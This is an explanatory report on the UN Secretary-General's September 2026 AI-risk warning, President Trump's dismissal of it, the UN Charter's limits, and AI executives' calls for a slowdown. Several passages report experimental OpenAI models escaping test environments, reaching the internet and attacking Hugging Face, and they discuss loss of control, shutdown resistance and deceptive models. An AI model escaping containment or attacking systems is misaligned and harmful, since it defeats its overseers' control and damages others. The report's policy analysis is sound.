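# The UN Secretary-General's September 2026 warning on AI risk and President Trump's dismissal of it

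## Who said what, and what a Secretary-General can do

In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and US President Donald Trump publicly disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous enough to need new limits. On Sunday 13 September Trump said that people were raising dangers that would never come about, according to Digi.no's *FN-sjefen slår KI-alarm*, a Norwegian news report. The next day he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the idea of AI destroying the world was a hoax. On Wednesday 16 September Guterres told reporters in New York that governments must not ignore such concerns, especially when they came from the people developing the technology. *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (Slodkowski, 2026), a Reuters story of the same day, described Guterres as at odds with Trump, but none of the remarks it quotes from Guterres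 mentions Trump.

AI companies had started the argument. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI then echoed him, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). A slowdown here means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly, and frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, together with the companies that build them. All three companies are American, so the US government had the most legal power over them, and President Trump had just dismissed the alarm. Guterres could appeal to every government but had no authority to order any of them to act.

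### What the UN Charter allows

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, says little about the Secretary-General. Article 97 makes the holder the "chief administrative officer", or head of the staff. Article 98 adds an annual report and any tasks the UN's main bodies assign. Article 99 gives the office its only independent political power, which is to bring to the Security Council any matter the Secretary-General believes may endanger international peace, whether or not any government agrees. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government and commits member states not to try to influence the office, so contradicting an American president is within the job.

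Article 99 lets a Secretary-General bring a matter before the Security Council, but it does not oblige the Council to act. Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire, but the United States vetoed it.

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Under Article 10 it may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, which states are free to ignore. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority (Article 18), and if a question of that kind requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council (Article 11). The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself, since it approves the budget and can create new bodies. In 2025, at Guterres's urging, it set up the Independent International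 Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence but do not make rules, according to the Associated Press story *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The Assembly can therefore commission a study of AI and host debate among governments, but it cannot order a company to stop training a model. The Secretary-General cannot summon the Assembly to a special session at will, because Article 20 requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of members.

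Only the Security Council can bind states. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. To impose measures on an unwilling state, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace (Article 39). It may then order sanctions, including a full or partial break in economic relations or communications (Article 41), or authorise force (Article 42).

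On paper, the Security Council could use these powers to declare some form of AI development a threat to the peace and require every state to restrict it. Article 2 of the UN Charter generally keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and regulating a Californian company appears to be such a matter. But the same article makes an exception for enforcement measures of this kind.

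Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes in favour for a Security Council decision, including those of the five permanent members, which gives each of the five a veto (in practice an abstention does not count as one). The United States and China, which have the leading AI industries, are both permanent members, so each can block any Council decision to limit its own AI companies. Each could also block a Charter amendment to remove the veto, because an amendment takes effect only once all five permanent members have ratified it (Article 108). States could also write a treaty on AI, but it would bind only the states that join it.

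The United States can veto a binding Security Council decision on AI, but it cannot block a meeting about AI by itself. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which need nine votes from any members, and by long practice the Council treats its agenda as procedural.

A warning like the one of 16 September can help put a subject on the agenda, but it can do no more than that. Guterres spoke six days before heads of state and government arrived for the Assembly's high-level week, and said AI would be a major subject of his talks with them. Not everything on that week's calendar was due to him. On 14 September, two days before his press conference, a French diplomatic source said the Security Council would meet on AI the following week, RTL Today reported. When a reporter asked whether the gathering was the moment for an AI summit, Guterres answered that there was no time to prepare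 one properly, according to the Jamaica Gleaner.

His position was weak in other ways too. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so most of any follow-up falls to his successor. The Assembly appoints that successor on the Council's recommendation, which means the United States can veto any candidate. In an interview published in AsiaOne's *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems* (2026), Guterres described the Council as paralysed when it comes to ending conflicts. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) adds that major powers increasingly bypassed the UN during his tenure. The best evidence that a Secretary-General can still get results is the Scientific Panel, which exists because a Secretary-General kept asking for it, although its role so far is only advisory.

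### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

The people quoted in September 2026 were often talking about different dangers. It helps to keep three of them apart.

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that works as they want it to. For example, a criminal might use AI to break into a hospital's computers, or a state might use it to run a disinformation campaign. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of misuse on 13 September when he said that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order and singled out two American models for their hacking abilities. Guterres also warned of misuse at a Security Council debate in September 2025, where he said that AI-enabled cyberattacks can disrupt critical infrastructure in minutes, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

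Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It can happen without a malicious user. Amodei's call for a slowdown rested largely on this fear. Public worry had also grown since OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure test environments, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that stores code. Such an event can be serious and still leave people able to shut the system down, so it is better described as a partial loss of control.

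Misuse and loss of control are ways AI could cause harm, and human extinction is the most extreme possible result. Misuse might lead to extinction through an engineered pathogen, for instance, and loss of control might do so if a system could both cause enormous damage and resist being switched off. Either could also do far less harm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the week before Guterres spoke, was making a claim about extinction when he said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out.

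People who mix these three up can end up arguing about different things. Trump described the hoax as the claim that AI "is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". That claim combines loss of control with extinction, so someone could agree with Trump's entire denial and still want strict rules because of cyberattacks. Likewise, a wave of AI-assisted hacking would be evidence about misuse but would show very little about whether a future system will escape its makers' control. Guterres was no more exact when he spoke of a "gigantic disaster" at global level, which could describe any of the three.

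The Scientific Panel has been more careful. Its preliminary report of July 2026, as quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner, lists both AI's "potential use as a destructive tool" and "challenges associated with controlling the technology". *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), quotes the Panel's warning that AI could do catastrophic damage, whether "on its own or due to malicious users". Both passages distinguish misuse from loss of control, and neither mentions extinction.

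### Existential threats, guardrails and races to the bottom

In writing on AI safety, an existential threat is usually one that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Guterres uses the phrase more loosely. *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), Global Issues' reprint of the UN's own news report, lists the three existential threats he named on 16 September as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Hardly anyone expects inequality to cause human extinction, so he means something closer to a danger that could undo societies. A headline saying he predicted extinction overstates what he said.

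"Runaway" is also ambiguous. It suggests a system that its makers no longer control, but Guterres had used it in July to describe pace, when he said AI was "advancing at runaway speed" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*).

Guardrails are limits that keep AI from causing harm. They include laws, technical safeguards built into or around a model, and rules that a company sets for itself, such as the code of conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September. Guterres applied the word to AI in 2023 (*Urging Creation of Guardrails, Secretary-General Tells AI for Good Summit*), and in December 2024 he pressed the Security Council for international guardrails (UN Geneva, *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024). In September 2026 he wanted the countries at the frontier of AI to agree on common guardrails.

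Trump used the word "guardrails" in two other senses, so two politicians can both favour guardrails and still disagree about what they are. Slodkowski reports him saying that the United States already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies, which means national law. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, quotes him saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which means a person.

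A race to the bottom is competition in which each developer or country cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. The expression comes from older disputes over tax and labour law, in which governments undercut one another's standards to attract business. For example, two AI companies might each want to spend three months testing a new model before release. Neither would lose ground if both did, but if only one does, its rival reaches customers first. Neither can see what the other is doing, so each has a reason to shorten its tests, and both end up with less safety than either wanted. Companies that compete hard on speed, price or ability without cutting their safety work are not in a race to the bottom.

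The same trap explains why almost nobody favors restraint by one side alone. Guterres said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Trump argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China, according to Basu. Both men assumed that a rival would keep developing AI if one side stopped. Guterres concluded that the rivals need common limits and some way to check on each other, while Trump concluded that the United States should stay ahead.

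### Timeline

- July 2023: The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- October 2023: Guterres launches a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which has 39 members.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, the mandate for the UN's later work on AI governance, according to UNRIC.
- August 2025: The General Assembly establishes the Scientific Panel.
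- 1 July 2026: Guterres presents the Panel's preliminary report with its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, at the event transcribed in United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026: Governments and other parties hold the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown.
- 13–14 September 2026: Trump dismisses the warnings.
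- 16 September 2026: Guterres says governments cannot ignore them.
- 22 September 2026: Guterres urges world leaders to regulate AI in his last General Assembly address, as reported by Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*.
- 23 November 2026: Guterres calls for a global framework on AI safety, according to Emirates 24|7's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).
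- 31 December 2026: Guterres's term ends.

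## The UN's work on AI up to August 2026

By September 2026 Guterres had been raising AI at the UN for nine years, and in 2023 he had argued that governments should listen to the people who build it. After that, UN member states set up a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, and the United States went from leading a UN resolution on AI to voting against the panel's members.

### Early warnings, 2017 to 2023

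In *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), delivered on 19 September, Guterres listed seven threats facing the world. The sixth, the dark side of innovation, included AI, cyberwar and genetic engineering. He said AI could improve lives spectacularly but could also disrupt labour markets and the social fabric. He thought governments and international organisations were not ready for it, and he offered the UN as a place to discuss what to do. He did not mention people losing control of AI systems. By his later count, only two other leaders used the words "artificial intelligence" that year.

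In 2018 the Secretary-General told the General Assembly that the prospect of machines with the power to take human life was "morally repugnant", according to Ynet's *UN chief warns of technology's 'serious dangers'*. A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, later became his most specific demand on AI.

Existential risk entered Guterres's speeches after the release of ChatGPT. On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that the alarm over generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, was "loudest from the developers who designed it". Scientists and experts had put the danger on a par with nuclear war. Guterres (2023) said in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, "We must take those warnings seriously." But the briefing was mostly about hate and lies online, and he added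 that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing.

Five weeks later the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, gave three reasons AI would be hard to govern: powerful models were already available to the public, they could be moved around the world with little trace (unlike nuclear material), and private companies led the field to an extent seen in few other strategic technologies.

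He also welcomed calls from some states for a new UN body, and named three possible models with very different powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research. He singled out the atomic agency in his September 2023 address to the Assembly, The Washington Times (2023) reported. States eventually created a body much closer to the IPCC.

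Neither the United States nor China objected to a UN role at the July 2023 meeting. Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the Biden administration said the United States would work with other states, companies and civil society, and promoted an American declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. DeLaurentis worried about misinformation and cyberattacks. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted leading technology companies to avoid developing technology with serious negative consequences, and wanted developing countries to have equal access to AI. He also supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

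Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, and asked them to build up their own ability to test AI systems. Anthropic had therefore been asking governments to get involved for at least three years when its chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026.

### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

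Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and convened it on 26 October 2023 with a one-year mandate. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers or governments.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, identified a "global governance deficit". The body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none. Some of these initiatives date from Trump's first term, so the United States had not always avoided international agreements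 on AI, at least non-binding ones among a smaller group.

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency, which its members discussed only in a closing chapter on institutional models.

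States took up the first two ideas almost at once. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Compact covers digital technology in general, and in it governments decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025), Annalena Baerbock called the Compact the world's first common agreement on how AI should be governed. The Compact is not a treaty, and it left the design of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiation.

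Agreement at the UN between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, was at its highest in 2024. That year the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both countries later accepted the Compact.

### How the Scientific Panel works

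One resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, seven months after Trump returned to office. American diplomats called a vote on a different text at the same meeting and cast the only vote against it, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records no American objection to the AI resolution.

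The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes when it sees a need. Its co-chairs present the report at the Global Dialogue and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The Panel's main limit is that its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that current safety tests miss certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, and that this matters to any government considering testing rules. It could not recommend such rules, let alone a pause. The Panel also has no power to inspect a company or demand its data. AI companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI, so the Panel depends on what they and outside researchers choose to publish.

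Guterres drew up a list of 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly then appointed them. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them together. The list had to balance regions, genders and levels of technological development, and it could include no UN employees and no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The United States could therefore have at most two of the 40 seats, although the Panel estimates that it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so.

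The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Bengio's views on policy were already well known. In September 2025, before his appointment, he told the Security Council that he and some 200 others had just called for international red lines against unacceptable AI risks. The Panel may not prescribe policy, so critics can easily use his advocacy against it, though that advocacy doesn't make the Panel's assessments wrong.

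Members serve for three years, until February 2029. The resolution gives the Panel no budget line. It provides for Secretariat support "within existing resources" and for voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly can reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

### What the Global Dialogue can decide

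The Global Dialogue is open to all governments and to "relevant stakeholders", which in practice means companies, researchers, technical experts and civil society groups. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme consists of a plenary session, a segment for senior government figures, the Panel's report and discussions by theme. The listed themes include safety, human rights, open-source models, human oversight and the gap between rich and poor countries.

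The Dialogue can decide very little. It normally produces a summary by two co-chairs, again one each from a developed and a developing country (Estonia and El Salvador for the first meeting). The resolution gives participants no power to adopt rules, and the Miami Herald's *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children* reported that the Geneva meeting of July 2026 was "not intended to forge a treaty". The second Dialogue, which UNRIC lists for May 2027 in New York, has a slightly stronger mandate, because its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" to feed into the review of the Compact. Even if everything went to plan, the Dialogue would not give governments an agreed text on AI governance before 2027.

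States had also trimmed the advisory body's proposals. They cut the number of meetings from two a year to one, and the resolution leaves out the proposal that governments use the meetings to share information about serious AI incidents. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. This exclusion probably made the resolution easier to accept, but the same models can serve both civilian and military purposes, as Guterres pointed out in Geneva.

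### The United States rejects global governance

The United States publicly hardened its position on 24 September 2025, four weeks after the resolution passed, at a high-level Security Council debate on AI chaired by South Korea. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, as quoted by Axios (2025).

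The United Nations transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) contains his fuller argument. Kratsios said that broad regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that AI will serve tyranny. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he considered dangers to progress. A senior American official had therefore told the Council much the same thing as Trump, in more diplomatic language, a year before Trump used the word "hoax". Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI could destabilise relations between states, but he objected to talk of existential risk and to control by international bodies. He preferred deals between sovereign countries, built on American technology.

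Trump had sounded friendlier a day earlier, when he told the General Assembly that he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role" in a project to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. That project would not limit AI itself, though. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Kratsios's statement as a sharp break with earlier American positions. The United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris earlier in 2025, but its officials had not explicitly rejected global governance then.

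China took nearly the opposite position in the same debate. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, wanted the UN to play "a central role in global AI governance" and welcomed both new bodies. He said AI must remain under human control and warned against an arms race. He also attacked "decoupling" and "high fences around a small yard", a phrase that Chinese officials use for American restrictions on technology exports. China therefore combined its support for the UN's work with a demand for easier access to foreign technology. It gave up fairly little by supporting the new bodies, because neither could impose limits on Chinese AI companies.

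The United States and Russia, two of the five countries with a veto, both resisted a larger role for the Council, for different reasons. Russia's representative said an unrestrained AI race could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. But he doubted that AI in general belonged on the Council's agenda, and complained that Western states had too many seats there.

In that debate, Bengio raised two ideas that became central in September 2026. He told the Council that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that states should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also said international agreements would need verification technology, as nuclear agreements do, because countries may not trust each other.

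Later in 2025, American diplomats repeated their position in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security. The US government called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" but said it was ready to engage with other countries.

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by recorded vote on 12 February 2026. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States requested one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 member states did not vote.

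The American representative gave national sovereignty as the main reason. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Ukraine had a narrower reason. Its representative supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who he said helped run a leading state-owned bank. China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building in developing countries as a core issue.

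The Panel summarises research and may not recommend policy, so it cannot regulate anything, and the American objection does not describe it well. The objection makes more sense as a prediction about where the process was heading. Guterres had spoken in favour of an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and he told the Council in September 2025 that the world needed "coherent global regulatory frameworks". A government that opposed such frameworks therefore had some reason to oppose the Panel as a first step towards them.

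Eight days after the vote, Kratsios again said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, this time at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control.

### Guterres in Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

When the Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait". According to the United Nations, he argued that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and their citizens would have in the outcome.

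He set out what he wanted at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. Guterres named four priorities:

- **Safety.** He asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach, keep it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in crisis to a human.
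- **Red lines.** By this he meant human rights, and human responsibility for high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. Bengio's red lines of 2025 were a broader idea, covering any AI risk that the world should consider unacceptable.
- **Capacity.** He promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries, and said more than 20 states had nominated centres for a training and exchange network.
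- **Transparency.** He wanted major AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems, and to run all data centres on renewable power by 2030.

Guterres said in the speech that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which humans and machines coexist, and that institutions built for machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide". But most of his concrete proposals dealt with children, rights, inequality and the environment, and he did not ask anyone to slow down. His request for common baselines came closest to the later dispute, but he did not say what the baselines should be, who would check them or what would happen to a company that fell short.

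Eleven days later, Guterres spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he gave three priorities, with capacity first, safety second and environmental sustainability third. He repeated the call for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility. Human rights had been a separate priority in Geneva, but in Shanghai he covered them in a short sentence under safety.

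He also praised President Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance as a strong message of Chinese leadership, and described the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, as its natural development. He called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, help countries that cannot afford to build their own. But they are difficult to recall or restrict after release, a problem close to the one Guterres described to the Security Council in 2023. He did not address this tension in Shanghai. The speech is unlikely to have reassured the US administration, which already saw the UN as a threat to America's lead in AI.

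The Secretary-General's oldest specific demand was a ban on autonomous weapons. In July 2023 he called for states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated that date to the Security Council in September 2025. In Geneva in July 2026 he still said that international law must ban "killer robots", but he gave no date and said only that states were "already at the discussion table". The Panel and the Dialogue could not address autonomous weapons because the General Assembly had limited both to civilian AI.

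## AI company leaders call for a slowdown, early September 2026

Guterres had asked governments for common safety tests, but the demand to slow AI down came from inside the companies building it. That demand reached the wider public on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). His job had been to make AI more capable, since a language model gains most of its raw ability in pretraining, the first stage of building it, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

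Coxon said that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Chen, 2026, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*). He was describing what his colleagues think could happen, which is a weaker claim than a prediction that it will. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), gave him some support, putting the odds that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at above 10%. Hubinger also said Anthropic had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

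Chen's headline conflates the two statements. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, to 2036, not about 2030. His estimate shows that at least one senior researcher took extinction seriously, but not that most people in the industry agreed or shared Coxon's date.

*'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both of his former employers of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution, and argued that companies should not settle questions of safety in private. The following weekend he said on American television that developers were building a mind "without understanding what it wants", according to the Associated Press story *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He wanted international rules as well as self-regulation, and hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusion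 and agree to slow down.

AI executives had already been discussing a slowdown for months. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. By early September, Pachocki had gone further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

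### Amodei's proposal of 12 September

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, which then does the same job better. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that AI abilities keep growing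 quickly and that alignment doesn't improve much.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
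2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The slowdown was meant to cover every frontier AI company, starting with those in democracies. Amodei didn't make it depend on a trigger, such as a new accident or a particular level of AI ability, because he thought the reasons for it already existed. Companies would keep training models but take "adequate time" to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

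Amodei was less specific about how much to slow down. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. That is the time he hoped to gain, and it does not set a limit on how fast a company may go. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack and researchers could learn little about such behaviour from them. By 2026, researchers had plenty to study.

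All three steps involved governments. Amodei wanted them to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic on evaluators. He also wanted government support for the second step, because some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". The main difficulty is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third step is diplomacy, which companies cannot conduct themselves.

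Amodei had previously rejected a slowdown because of China. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he called AI an existential risk in January 2026 but thought slowing it was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he thought the industry could slow down without giving up America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he summarised his China policy as seeking coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips.

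That policy's controls may help preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they also give Beijing a reason to see talk of a joint slowdown as an attempt to hold it back. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering" within days. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, attributes that reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment. Singer thought China's position might change once its own companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their models.

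### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg respond

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed Amodei the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Such unity was unusual among companies that had been feuding for years, but the agreement was general. Superville and Tang write that Altman and Musk "publicly agreed with Amodei", and AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that both said AI development needs to slow down. Neither story reports that Musk promised to change anything at SpaceXAI, or that either man accepted all three steps.

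*Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026) reports that Altman was open to slowing down voluntarily together with other labs. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence and to require suitable safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the plan was less detailed than Amodei's and gave governments no role. Amodei also wanted shared limits, but he and Altman differed on whether the law should impose them.

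Mark Zuckerberg kept Meta out of the call for a slowdown. According to AsiaOne, he said on 16 September that every AI company has to ensure its technology is safe. On that view, each company is responsible for its own safety, whether or not they all move at the same speed. This doesn't flatly contradict the July statement, which Meta's chief scientist had signed, because the signers had asked only for the means to slow down if it became necessary. Meta's absence still mattered for Amodei's second step. Leicht warned that if one major developer stays out, "we still face almost as much risk".

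Much of the coverage treated the executives as having hit the brakes. It is worth separating what they could have been offering:

- **A call for rules** asks a government to bind every company. Amodei made one in June, when he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Rules of this kind need not slow development at all.
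- **A call for a coordinated slowdown** asks rivals to go more slowly together. It costs the caller nothing until the others agree. Amodei's second step belongs here, as does Altman's offer to slow down along with other labs.
- **A promise to slow down alone** binds the company that makes it, whatever its rivals do.

The evaluators were Anthropic's only unilateral commitment among the three steps, and they can report on a company's work without delaying it. Amodei did not promise on 12 September that Anthropic would slow down alone. Puel called the unilateral measures modest.

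### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a technology investor and co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied on 13 September that Amodei and the other leaders were setting the pace themselves and had the power to slow down. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (quoted in Superville and Tang). Unlike President Trump's dismissal of the danger, Sacks's objection holds even if the danger is real.

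AI companies had already said that competition kept any single lab from slowing down alone, a view that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized in July. Anthropic had argued in more detail in June that a pause by one lab would change little except who leads the field, according to Quartz (2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others.

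Sacks had suggested an agreement among companies rather than a pause by one. But American companies may not be free to make such an agreement. Leicht noted that some people thought the president could use competition law to stop the industry from coordinating. If so, the companies would need help from the administration Sacks was advising, and Trump had shown no interest in giving it. An American agreement would also leave out Chinese developers.

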